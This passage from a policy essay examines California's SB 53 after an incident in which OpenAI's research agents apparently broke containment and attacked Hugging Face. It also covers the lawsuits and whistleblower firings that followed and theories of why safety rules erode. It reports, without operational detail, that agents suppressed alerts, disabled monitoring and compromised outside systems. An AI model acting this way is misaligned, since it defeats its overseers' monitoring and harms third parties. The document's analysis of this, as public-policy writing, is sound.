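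The request addresses a real weakness, because an internal research model was mainly responsible for what happened in July. It would also remove the need to wait for an injury. But OpenAI defines a serious incident narrowly, as conduct that could get past "a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack fits that definition, and the Medicare breach probably does. The attack on OpenAI's own cloud infrastructure doesn't seem to, because no third party was involved. The hijacking of a German wiki site probably doesn't either, unless the agents reached something confidential there. An agent that disabled its monitoring and went no further might also fall outside the definition, though a court could read the word "could" broadly.

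OpenAI had little to lose by asking, because its own worst incident was already public and the new duties would apply to its competitors too. Mission Local also reports that OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, the broader bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, believes the earlier one would have covered the attack, though he is not neutral, since he was running for Congress partly on his record on AI. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down. The audits would at least have given someone outside OpenAI a reason to look at its safeguards, but it is unclear whether an annual audit would have caught this weakness in time.

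### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, found a possible violation using only documents that OpenAI had published. In May, OpenAI issued the safety framework that SB 53 requires. In it, the company promised to assess every new model for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI would assign each model a tier from one to three for each risk, with stronger safeguards for higher tiers.

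OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), none of the accompanying documents gave any tiers. The Midas Project counts this as at least three violations, which could cost OpenAI up to $1 million each.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document only explains how its practices fit particular legal requirements. This defence is reasonable for cyberattacks, because OpenAI gave Astra the older policy's highest rating and published it, so readers were still warned even though the newer label was missing. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the older policy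 doesn't cover that risk at all. OpenAI might have assigned the tiers privately, but SB 53 also requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments.

The law lets a watchdog allege a legal violation when a company breaks its safety promises, whereas it could only complain when those promises were voluntary. But there is no public sign that the attorney general has sought a fine over the missing tiers. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

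### The attorney general's lawsuit

Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, chiefly under older laws. The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its law on public nuisances, meaning conduct that interferes with rights a community shares. Neither the title page nor the introduction cites SB 53. Bonta is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's fines of $2,500 per violation for each defendant, rather than SB 53's $1 million. The case doesn't appear to depend on SB 53, though it could still come in indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, which would include a breach of SB 53.

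The older laws have some advantages for Bonta. SB 53's ban on false statements is narrow, and the law doesn't regulate how securely a company must test its models. A nuisance claim lets Bonta challenge the testing itself and ask a judge to order changes. He also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations, which could cost it far more than the fines. The fines would total only $400,000 if a court counted 80 violations against each of the two defendants, but it could count many more by treating each misleading statement or misled customer as a separate violation.

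Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, but broke its own internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain the models. He blames a culture that puts growth and speed ahead of safety, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If the policies he refers to include the framework that OpenAI published in May, he may be describing a breach of SB 53, though he does not call it one.

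His criticism of OpenAI for removing safeguards during experiments seems unfair, because a company can't find out how well a model hacks if the model refuses to try. His criticism of the containment and monitoring is stronger, because turning off safeguards makes both more important.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI had published and said it would keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed similar breakouts. But Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew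 about. No court has ruled on the dispute yet.

Other states also questioned OpenAI without needing a law like SB 53. Iowa's attorney general led 15 states in demanding answers on 3 August, as she announced in *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

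### Why OpenAI changed its testing

After the attack, OpenAI isolated its test environments more thoroughly, tightened restrictions on internet access and added monitoring, Xinhua reports. It also paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls, according to Fortune (2026).

SB 53 contributed little to this, because the process by which disclosure is meant to change conduct failed at an early step. OpenAI noticed the danger in May but did not act on it, and under the state's interpretation of the law, the company never had to disclose it. Emergency officials therefore had no incident report to follow up.

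The process worked better outside SB 53. Hugging Face's announcement forced a response, and outside experts demanded details. OpenAI promised a technical report three days after admitting its part, according to Fortune (2026), and published it on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research produced an independent account, and attorneys general had the power to follow up. But much of this depended on OpenAI's consent. OpenAI confined the outside review to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warning signs in May. The reviewers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards or its response had worked, according to Mission Local.

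Relying on voluntary disclosure also penalizes companies for being candid. Boone notes that Bonta's complaint uses OpenAI's own admissions against it, including an October report that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring. Companies should be held accountable in this way, but a competitor's lawyers might conclude that it is safer to publish nothing. In July, KQED could name only two frontier developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had disclosed containment failures, and it warned that the others' silence did not mean they had had none. A broader reporting duty would legally require all of them to disclose such failures.

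### The employees who warned executives

There is no public evidence that a protected whistleblower report contributed to any of these disclosures. Such reports are confidential, so one could exist, but the known warnings came through other channels.

The best-documented event is the two OpenAI employees' warning about poor monitoring. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes the *New York Times* article as saying that its reporters saw the messages. The employees told the reporters that executives had added no security measures in response. This is stronger evidence than the lawmakers' later summary of the story, though it still gives mainly the employees' side.

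The employees emailed executives, and nobody has reported whether they also used the anonymous channel that SB 53 requires or whether the board heard about their concerns. If they had gone to Bonta instead, they might have struggled to qualify for protection. Unless OpenAI had broken a law or its own framework, they would have needed reasonable cause, before any of the models had attacked anyone, to believe that weak monitoring could lead to a catastrophe on SB 53's scale.

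The *Times* published the story on 29 September, and Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena the next day. The timing is probably a coincidence, because his office had already announced its investigation. But the story gave outsiders evidence that OpenAI's executives had known about the problem. METR and Redwood had agreed not to address whether the executives knew.

OpenAI fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang that same week. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the attack, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact there. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. He says communicating with METR was his job. Wang says OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She says the company had given her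 access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it did not link the firings to METR or to the attack.

Outsiders can't settle that dispute, but it can still frighten other employees. In a joint letter, the three wrote that discussion of the firings was making current staff "afraid to speak". They also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify giving outside auditors less access.

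Employees at AI companies had already been speaking to the press anonymously. In April 2026 AIWI, a whistleblower support organisation, counted 16 cases in which the insider was anonymous and six in which the insider was named. If a company identifies an anonymous source, SB 53 may not stop it from firing that person.

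## The argument that the benefits will not last

OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 about a month after it admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. Sceptics of AI regulation doubt that support of this kind outlives the headlines. Their case can be set out in four premises:

1. The benefits of transparency rules and whistleblower protections are thinly spread, delayed and hard to see, while the costs fall on a few well-organised companies.
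2. Governments respond mainly to organised groups, the next election and rivalry with other states.
3. The fear that helps to pass such safeguards also strengthens unrelated demands, some of them harmful.
4. Once a rule or an agency exists, people can turn it to other ends.

If all this is right, the safeguards will probably erode, losing their effect, or be repurposed to serve ends they were not made for. Repurposing is worse because it can leave the public worse off than having no law, while erosion leaves the public roughly where it started, after some years of protection.

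The premises about organised groups come from the economists Mancur Olson and George Stigler. The blogger Maxwell Tabarrok applied similar ideas to AI in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* (2024). He was writing about government control of AI in general, more than a year before SB 53 became law, so his argument may not apply to rules on disclosure and whistleblowing.

### Why a few companies can out-lobby millions of people

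People who share an interest often fail to act on it, even when they agree about what they want. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) explained that if a campaign succeeds, everyone in the group benefits, including those who did nothing, so each member would rather leave the work to the others. Small groups escape this problem more easily because each member gets a larger share of the benefit of its own effort. In *collective action* (2008), an encyclopedia entry, Olson noted that this share is a tenth in a group of ten identical members and a millionth in a group of a million.

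Suppose a group of *n* members would gain *B* in total from winning a political fight, and one member can raise the chance of winning by *p* at a cost of *c*. A self-interested member will act alone only if:

*p* × *B* / *n* > *c*

Suppose, to use invented figures, that five AI companies would together save $100 million if California weakened a disclosure rule. One of them can raise the chance of that by 20 percentage points with a $2 million campaign. Its expected gain is 0.2 × $100 million / 5 = $4 million, so the campaign is worth paying for. Forty million Californians would together lose $1 billion, ten times what the companies would save, but that is only $25 each. Even a resident who could lower the chance by 20 points would have an expected gain of only $5.

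Olson thought this explained why business had so many lobbyists. In an official index of American lobbying from the late 1940s, 825 of 1,247 organisations represented business.

Transparency rules seem especially vulnerable to this problem. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003) observe in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that the people who use disclosed information, such as consumers, investors and local residents, are rarely organised to defend the rules that produce it. People saved from a catastrophe by an AI safety rule may never learn that they were in danger.

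But Olson limited his theory in ways that sceptics of AI regulation tend to leave out. He thought a single industry was powerful on questions that mattered mainly to itself, because it was usually the only organised group involved. On questions that divided the whole country, he thought it faced other large organisations and did much worse. AI companies should therefore find it easier to narrow a definition in a committee than to repeal a law that voters have heard of.

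Olson also wrote that his theory was not particularly useful for studying philanthropic groups, and many of the organisations that watch AI companies are nonprofits. The Midas Project found OpenAI's missing risk tiers without needing contributions from the Californians who stood to benefit. A few committed people can do this work even if most people don't help, though these nonprofits may also run out of money or interest.

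### What industries want from the state

Olson's logic suggests that companies will fight rules they dislike. Stigler, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), went further and argued that industries usually seek regulation and get it designed for their benefit. They want subsidies, limits on new competitors, restrictions on rival products and help with fixing prices. A politician who refuses industries these favours makes determined enemies of them, and few voters notice or reward the refusal.

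One of Stigler's examples involved rules that looked like ordinary protection for roads. In the early 1930s, American states limited the weight of trucks, which were starting to take business from railways. Texas and Louisiana limited cargo to 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Protecting roads doesn't seem to explain the difference, since the damage a truck does to a road doesn't depend on how many stations it serves.

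Stigler's statistical evidence was weaker. He found that states with longer rail journeys, where trucks threatened railways less, allowed heavier trucks. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, relay a public-safety explanation, that thinly populated states have both longer rail journeys and fewer people for heavy trucks to endanger. They also point out that many of the period's environmental and consumer rules passed despite industry opposition. Within a few years of Stigler's article, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the barriers to competition that he thought industries would protect. Stigler accepted that not every large industry gets what it wants.

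The economist Sam Peltzman offers a more moderate version of the theory. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he accepts that a rule can improve safety on balance and still help large companies against small ones. For instance, an established company can afford to test a new drug for safety more easily than a start-up can. SB 53 mostly avoids this problem because its heaviest duties apply only to large developers. A large developer that wanted to profit from the law would have to get those duties extended to smaller rivals, which would at least be easy to notice.

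### Elections and foreign rivals

Tabarrok adds that governments have weak incentives to care about catastrophic AI risk in particular, because most of the harm would fall outside any one country's borders and after its current leaders had left office. He compares this with public debt and climate change, which governments have willingly left to later generations.

He also expects governments to exempt themselves. He writes that they regulated nuclear technology strictly but still raced each other to build the most dangerous weapons ever made, while civilian nuclear power stagnated. SB 53 partly supports this worry because its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

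Rivalry between countries can also weaken rules on private companies. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) says that since 2022 a belief has spread among policymakers that a country must dismantle safety oversight to keep another power from dominating AI. Abiri thinks this belief is badly mistaken and that national security calls for stronger regulation. But policymakers who hold it can still repeal safety laws, so his diagnosis supports the sceptics' prediction even though he opposes deregulation.

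Several people objected when Tabarrok posted his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. David Mathers asked why, if governments reliably ignore safety, the US commerce secretary had wanted Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher, in a senior post at the government's new AI safety institute. Mathers also argued that a government can regulate companies heavily or lightly regardless of what it does with military AI. If commercial research drives the technology, slowing that research would also slow military uses.

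Oliver Sourbut, who worked at Britain's AI Safety Institute, reported that capable colleagues there were taking the threats seriously, but he also said the situation felt "contingent and precious". His comment is good evidence that a government can take AI risk seriously, but rather poor evidence that it will keep doing so.

On another forum, LessWrong, a commenter called cousin_it asked Tabarrok why anyone should trust companies instead, since they care about next quarter's profit. Tabarrok answered that companies are better than governments at weighing the future, because the price of an asset reflects what it will earn later. A farmer about to retire has a reason to look after the soil, since ruining it would lower the price of the farm, while a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell.

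But the farmer is a poor model for an AI company. A farmer who ruins the soil lowers the value of his own land, whereas a catastrophe caused by an AI model would mostly hurt people who own no shares in the company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, however large the damage. Tabarrok accepts that companies' incentives are "very misaligned in important ways", and says the question is whether governments can be relied on to improve them.

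### Fear that other people can use

Tabarrok argues that warnings about AI mainly strengthen whatever cause the listener already supports, and cites an exchange from Sam Altman's May 2023 testimony to the US Senate. Senator Richard Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs. Other senators wanted to discuss royalties for local news and for the country singer Garth Brooks.

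The hearing shows that politicians can hear a warning and think about a different issue, but not that the warning led to a bad law. Musicians and newspapers would have wanted royalties from AI companies even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

A commenter called Mjreard replied that advocates should be judged by what they add. In the early 2000s some people pushed Germany to invest in solar research, which Mjreard credits with enormous benefits for the climate. They did not have to support Germany's restrictions on nuclear power. They were choosing between a flawed energy policy with solar research and one without it. Another commenter, tlevin, made the related point that staying silent about AI doesn't stop other people from campaigning for counterproductive rules.

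Tabarrok conceded that Mjreard's reply was fair, but maintained that even narrow campaigns are risky, because most draw on fear of AI, which others can then use to support bad policies. That seems right for campaigns that depend on frightening people, and a moral panic, a surge of alarm out of proportion to the threat, would increase the risk. Whistleblower protections depend less on fear than most AI policies do. Much of the support for them came from anger at OpenAI's exit agreements, and people could share that anger even if they thought the risks of AI were small.

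Disclosure might even make misdirected fear less likely. Kokotajlo and the policy analyst Dean Ball argue in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024) that a misinformed public could pass laws that do more harm than good. They disagreed about the vetoed SB 1047 but agreed that people need to know what companies are building before deciding whether to regulate it.

### The National Environmental Policy Act

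Tabarrok's main example of repurposing is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which took effect in 1970. Before a federal agency carries out or approves a project that could significantly affect the environment, it has to study the likely effects and publish its findings. Tabarrok considers the movement behind the law extraordinarily successful because it got the federal government to restrict itself.

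He then argues that NEPA, which was meant to protect the environment, now obstructs the move away from fossil fuels. By his account, it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and for highways but not for high-speed rail. Its paperwork also hurts Terraform Industries, a small energy company, much more than it hurts Shell. He concludes that AI safety advocates should not expect to do much better.

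Even if Tabarrok describes the exemptions correctly, they don't by themselves show that the law was repurposed. That depends on when they were added and who asked for them. If Congress or an agency added them later under pressure from oil companies, they would fit his argument well. If they reflected an old judgement that certain small projects do little damage, they would look more like ordinary administration that has become outdated. His argument also needs an estimate of how many wind farms and railways would exist without NEPA, since local permits and the price of land delay them too. It should also count the harmful projects that agencies dropped or redesigned because of a review. Tabarrok doesn't settle these questions in his essay, so his examples fall well short of supporting his verdict that such laws are among the most environmentally damaging ever.

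NEPA is a closer analogy for SB 53 than it first appears, because it is largely a disclosure law. An agency may still approve a project after properly studying and publishing the damage it will do. But NEPA can delay projects for years, because they have to wait for the study and opponents can challenge the study in court as inadequate.

Under SB 53, a company can release a model on the day it publishes the required report, without waiting for approval, and only the attorney general can sue for penalties. A rival or a campaign group therefore can't use the law to delay a model the way opponents use NEPA to delay a wind farm. Tabarrok applied the comparison to proposals to issue permits for AI models. It would become more relevant to California if the state required verification and let officials delay a release until it was complete.

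### Whether the examples are typical

In tlevin's view, Tabarrok had shown only that governments regulate AI badly by default, not that campaigning for a particular rule does more harm than good. To establish the second claim, Tabarrok would have to show that failures like NEPA are more common than successes, or more relevant to AI. The successes tlevin listed were the Clean Air Act, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, and the bans on leaded petrol and ozone-depleting chemicals.

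Tabarrok replied that he had also explained why specific rules can backfire. He said that environmentalists got exactly the legal powers they asked for, and that those powers then served the government's usual incentives. This explains how a well-designed law could go wrong, but it doesn't answer tlevin's question about how often that happens.

tlevin offers the list of successes as an opinion, and it is no more systematic than Tabarrok's list of failures. A ban on leaded petrol also has little in common with a duty to publish risk assessments. Sarbanes–Oxley, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting scandals at companies such as Enron, is the most useful comparison because it combines financial disclosure with whistleblower protection. The whistleblower clause was still strong enough in 2024 for the Supreme Court to rule in an employee's favour in *Murray v. UBS Securities*. That one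 clause lasted 22 years disproves the claim that the benefits of such rules always fade, but not the claim that they usually do.

Some people who take the threat of erosion seriously still support regulation. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that he had raised the danger of regulatory capture many times, had probably called it the most likely outcome, and had seriously questioned whether his own work was helping. He still favoured trying regulation, which he compared to surgery on a patient who would probably die without it. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, distrusted that reasoning. He argued that someone who thinks the situation is nearly hopeless will accept large gambles, which could be disastrous if that person is wrong about the odds.

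Ngo's warning matters more when the gamble is larger. A government takeover of AI research would be a very large gamble. A law that lets an engineer report a dangerous test result is a small one, and the legislature can repeal it. Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, complains about writers who say they want narrow rules against catastrophic AI risk and then oppose each actual bill. People who argue from fragility can easily do the same, because they can always imagine how a bill might go wrong.

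### Are narrow reporting duties harder to capture?

Kokotajlo told LessWrong readers that he wanted targeted AI rules rather than more regulation of every kind. He wanted rules that were less likely to end in regulatory capture, where a regulated industry steers a rule towards its own interest. At a minimum, companies would have to tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could build artificial general intelligence in secret. They would also have to publish the goals and limits they intend their AI to have, with evidence that it has them, so everyone could see if the evidence was poor.

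A rule like this leaves the regulator with fewer decisions for companies to influence. Under the plan he later wrote with Ball, companies would publish their safety arguments but would not need a regulator to approve them. A regulator friendly to the companies could approve a dangerous model if its approval were required, but it could not take back information the public had already read.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a July 2026 supplement to a much more radical proposal by Kokotajlo and others, adds that secrecy makes officials dependent on the industry. If only companies and the government can see the evidence, the best-informed experts available to a regulator work for the companies it regulates. When the evidence is public, outsiders can also tell whether a regulator is being too soft on a company or punishing one it dislikes.

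But Kokotajlo also wrote that a complete pause in AI development would be harder to capture than "something more nuanced", and described the alternatives to a pause as more easily corrupted. That concern applies to reporting rules, which depend on detailed definitions. In the state's view, SB 53's definition of an incident excluded OpenAI's July attack. The *AI 2040* plan also concedes that publicity could discourage companies from doing safety research that might embarrass them, and expects leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch to object.

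Narrow reporting duties therefore seem well protected against being repurposed, because they give officials little power to misuse, but not against being weakened over time. Fung, Graham and Weil studied 18 disclosure policies for *Full Disclosure* and found that they were frequently ineffective or counterproductive, and that they had to stay ahead of companies looking for loopholes. Kokotajlo's argument also covers only the public parts of SB 53. Companies send the quarterly summaries on internal models to a single state office in confidence, which is close to the arrangement he warns about.

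### What would settle the question

Both sides of the debate argued mostly from favourite examples. Better evidence would come from following a large group of similar safeguards from the day they passed.

| Question | Evidence that safeguards are fragile | Evidence that they last |
|---|---|---|
| How many weaken? | Most lose force through amendment, weak enforcement, court rulings, delay or repeal | Most keep their force or become stricter |
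| How soon? | Within a few years, once press coverage fades | Only after decades, or when the danger has passed |
| Who pressed for the change? | The regulated companies, or officials worried about foreign rivals | The intended beneficiaries, or officials fixing a rule that worked badly |
| What is the rule used for? | A new purpose crowds out the original one | The original purpose survives alongside any new ones |

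A fair count of how often transparency rules lose their force has to include rules that have worked for 30 years without trouble, since few people write about them. The count could start with *Full Disclosure*, which, according to The American Prospect, identified 133 transparency policies that the federal government adopted between 1996 and 2005. If 100 of them had lost most of their force within ten years, the sceptics' case would be strong, and if only 15 had, it would be weak. The count would also have to include rules that grew stronger. Fung, Weil and colleagues (2002) describe some disclosure systems that improved over time and others that stagnated or became costly paperwork, which suggests that neither result is inevitable.

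How quickly a rule weakens matters because a temporary safeguard can still be worth having. If a rule has a 10% chance of losing its effect each year, it will last ten years on average. At 30%, it will last a little over three. Three years of honest incident reports could be very valuable if they covered the period when companies first built dangerous systems, but much less valuable if the rule lost its effect just before then.

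Timing also helps to test the explanation. *Full Disclosure*, in its chapter *What Makes Transparency Sustainable?*, describes how governments often write disclosure rules hastily in a crisis and then neglect them once news coverage fades. The chemical disaster in Bhopal, India, for example, led America to require reporting of toxic emissions. If neglect is the main cause, rules should weaken in quiet years, even without much lobbying. If organised companies are the main cause, there should be evidence of their influence in drafts, donations and meetings. Knowing who gained from a change is not enough, because an innocent explanation may fit the same facts, as the dispute over Stigler's trucks illustrates.

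So far, AI laws have mostly moved towards stricter rules, which the sceptics did not predict. Illinois added compulsory audits in July 2026, OpenAI asked for a stricter SB 53 in August, and Newsom ordered work on mandatory verification in September. But 2026 was a year of alarming incidents, and even a sceptic would expect support for regulation to be high in such a year. A harder test will come if a year or two passes without an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and companies ask legislators to relax a rule that few voters remember.

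## How moral panic can damage these safeguards

Disclosure rules can weaken in quiet years as voters forget why they wanted them, but intense alarm can also damage them. In September 2026, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic set off what *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) called a "frenzy". Dozens of members of Congress demanded urgent action, ranging from modest rules to a ban on the most advanced AI. President Trump dismissed the idea of AI destroying humanity as a hoax, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

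### What makes alarm a panic

The sociologist Stanley Cohen popularized the term "moral panic" in *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972), a study of Britain's reaction to two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Over Easter weekend in 1964, some of them fought, threw stones and broke windows in the seaside town of Clacton. The damage was minor, but newspapers reported it as if a mob had overrun the town. Police and courts treated later gatherings harshly, and Parliament raised the penalties for malicious damage. Cohen used "folk devils" to mean people whom the public casts as villains in this way.

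In *Moral Panics* (1994), Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda set out five criteria for recognising one:

- Concern: people become noticeably more worried about some group or its behaviour.
- Hostility: they blame that group and treat it as an enemy.
- Consensus: a substantial part of society agrees that the threat is real.
- Disproportion: the worry is much greater than the danger justifies.
- Volatility: the worry flares up suddenly and often dies down just as fast.

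Justified alarm can meet all of these criteria except disproportion. For example, people were right to fear polio, even when an outbreak scared them suddenly.

The related idea of an "availability cascade", described by Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein (1999), doesn't assume that the public is exaggerating. In a cascade, a belief seems more plausible the more often people hear it. Some people adopt the belief because others seem to know something, and some go along with it to protect their reputations. A true belief can spread this way as easily as a false one. When several Anthropic employees publicly backed their former colleague in September, they may have been joining a cascade or saying what they had believed for years.

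In Anthony Downs's "issue-attention cycle" (1972), the public discovers a problem and enthusiastically demands a solution, then realises what the solution would cost and gradually gets discouraged or bored. The problem may still be just as serious. But Downs noticed that agencies and programmes created during the burst of interest usually outlive it.

### The trouble with calling it a panic

To call a reaction disproportionate, a critic has to know how large the danger is. Cohen could compare the headlines about Clacton with the cost of the broken windows. Nobody can do the same for the claim that AI might kill everyone, because people disagree about how large that danger is. The sociologist P. A. J. Waddington raised a similar objection in 1986, when he complained that research on Britain's supposed panic over mugging had no standard for what a proportionate reaction would have been.

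In *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024) argue that talk of extinction crowds out reasoned debate and could lead policymakers to adopt rules that stifle useful inventions. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics raise concerns sensibly. Their signs of a panic include apocalyptic language, allusions to films such as *The Terminator*, calls for sweeping controls, and failure to mention the costs of those controls. Ignoring costs is a fair criticism of any argument. But the list mostly describes how people talk, and an accurate warning about extinction would also sound apocalyptic.

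Goode and Ben-Yehuda suggested tests for a moral panic that don't require knowing the true size of the danger. One is whether attention jumps when the danger has not changed. By that test, September 2026 looks rather like a panic. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned, wrote that AI developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before 2030. He was reporting developers' beliefs, not a new test result, and the models were no more dangerous the next day. Still, voters may not have known that developers believed this, and finding out is a reasonable cause for concern.

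The hostility criterion also fits AI awkwardly. Folk devils usually protest their innocence, but some of the most frightening claims about AI come from the people who build it. The alarm also followed real events, including the attack on Hugging Face, although none came close to catastrophe.

Alarm can damage safeguards whether or not it is exaggerated. People who are frightened for good reason can still write a bad law or hide information that the public needs.

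### Four ways alarm can do damage

Alarm can make companies less candid. If a company describes a danger frankly and campaigners and prosecutors quote the description against it, its lawyers will want to cut similar passages from its next report. A transparency rule can make a company publish a report, but it cannot stop the report from being vague. If alarm is having this effect, reports should get shorter or vaguer after a company suffers for its candour, while reports from companies that escaped criticism should stay much the same.

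Sweeping demands can also crowd out modest rules. Legislators have limited time, and a campaign for a ban can use it up. Supporters of a ban may come to see a reporting duty as pointless, while opponents may see it as the first step towards a ban. But a radical proposal can also make a modest one look reasonable, so a proposed ban alone isn't evidence of harm. Better evidence would be a modest bill that had enough support to pass and lost it when a ban was proposed.

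Fear of enemies or leaks can lead officials to withhold information. They are right to do so when the information would help an attacker and do little for anyone else. It does damage when the information would have warned the public and an attacker could have found it elsewhere. Years of secrecy without review would be another sign of damage.

Finally, public attention can fade before legislators fund enforcement, since they set budgets every year and the public may be watching only when the law passes. Unfilled posts, missed deadlines and fewer investigations would be evidence of this, especially if they followed a drop in news coverage.

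### Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor's core melted. Little radiation escaped, and most later studies found no detectable effect on nearby residents' health, but well over 100,000 people temporarily left the area.

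Better sharing of incident reports might have prevented the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had supplied both reactors, urged his company to send plants clearer instructions. A presidential commission under John Kemeny found later in 1979 that the operators at Three Mile Island had not received them when their valve stuck.

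The alarm after the accident led to many new safeguards. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tightened the rules on reporting incidents, stationed more inspectors permanently at plants, and required better training and emergency plans. It also kept its attention on the work, and was still tracking unfinished items from its post-accident plan around 1990.

Critics of regulation blame this response for the collapse of American reactor construction. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, by the research group AI Impacts, attributes the collapse to a "regulatory ratchet", in which the NRC kept adding requirements until new plants no longer made economic sense. But AI Impacts offers this as reassurance that a country can largely stop developing one technology without becoming a police state.

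The causes are more disputed than that account suggests. American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, so the industry was in trouble well before the accident. Demand for electricity had slowed after the 1973 oil crisis, and high interest rates made slow construction expensive. AI Impacts itself notes that the government had already lowered its forecast for nuclear power by 1973.

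However, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus (2016) found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of earlier ones, even excluding interest, and took 2.2 times as long to build. New rules that forced companies to redesign half-built plants probably account for some of the increase. So the alarm very likely worsened an already bad situation.

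Damage to an industry is different from damage to a safeguard. The high cost of reactors may be a good argument against the NRC's construction rules, but it doesn't show that the agency's reporting rules stopped working.

The nuclear case gives some support to the worry about candour. In December 1979 the utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant. It grades the plants and keeps the results confidential. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that utilities accepted this because another serious accident at any plant could have ruined them all. Executives also learned how their plants compared with their peers', which embarrassed the worst performers.

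The system seems to have worked. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the late 1990s, although the NRC's new rules presumably also contributed.

The Critical Mass Energy Project, an anti-nuclear group founded by Ralph Nader, wanted to read the institute's reports, which the NRC had received on condition that it not publish them. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the NRC could keep them secret, partly because companies might otherwise stop volunteering such information. The public therefore never saw some of the most honest assessments of nuclear plants. But incident reports were public, and officials could still inspect the plants. If the AI industry reviewed itself in private, no comparable regulator would oversee it.

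### Public information after September 2001

The fear that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 led American officials to hide a great deal of information that had nothing to do with the hijackers. This happened even though the fear was hardly a moral panic, since the attacks killed nearly 3,000 people.

In October 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took its entire website offline, then restored it in pieces. The Environmental Protection Agency took down chemical plants' descriptions of possible accidents and their plans for responding. The Government Printing Office told libraries to destroy a disc of data about water supplies. The Justice Department promised to defend agencies that withheld records, as long as they had a sound legal basis. In 2002 Congress made it a crime for federal officials to leak information that companies volunteered about weaknesses in critical infrastructure,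 and exempted that information from the public-records law.

Some of this was reasonable, since a terrorist could use a chemical plant's worst-case scenario to choose a target. But much of the information would have been little help to an attacker. RAND researchers examined 629 federal sources of geographic data in 2004 and judged that fewer than 1% were both useful to an attacker and hard to find elsewhere. They looked only at maps and similar data, so the figure may not hold for accident plans.

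Fear of terrorism after the attacks of September 11, 2001 also let companies reuse an earlier argument for secrecy. In 1999, Congress had restricted access to chemical plants' worst-case scenarios after the FBI and the chemical industry warned about publishing them online. It is hard to say how much of the secrecy came from fear and how much from companies that preferred not to explain what could go wrong.

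The restrictions were also hard to remove. In April 2013 an explosion at a fertiliser business in West, Texas, killed 15 people. A year later the state's attorney general, Greg Abbott, ruled that a state agency could refuse to tell people which dangerous chemicals companies stored near them. He cited a 2003 homeland security law and suggested that residents ask the companies. By then Texans had better evidence of danger from an ordinary accident than from a terrorist attack on a chemical plant.

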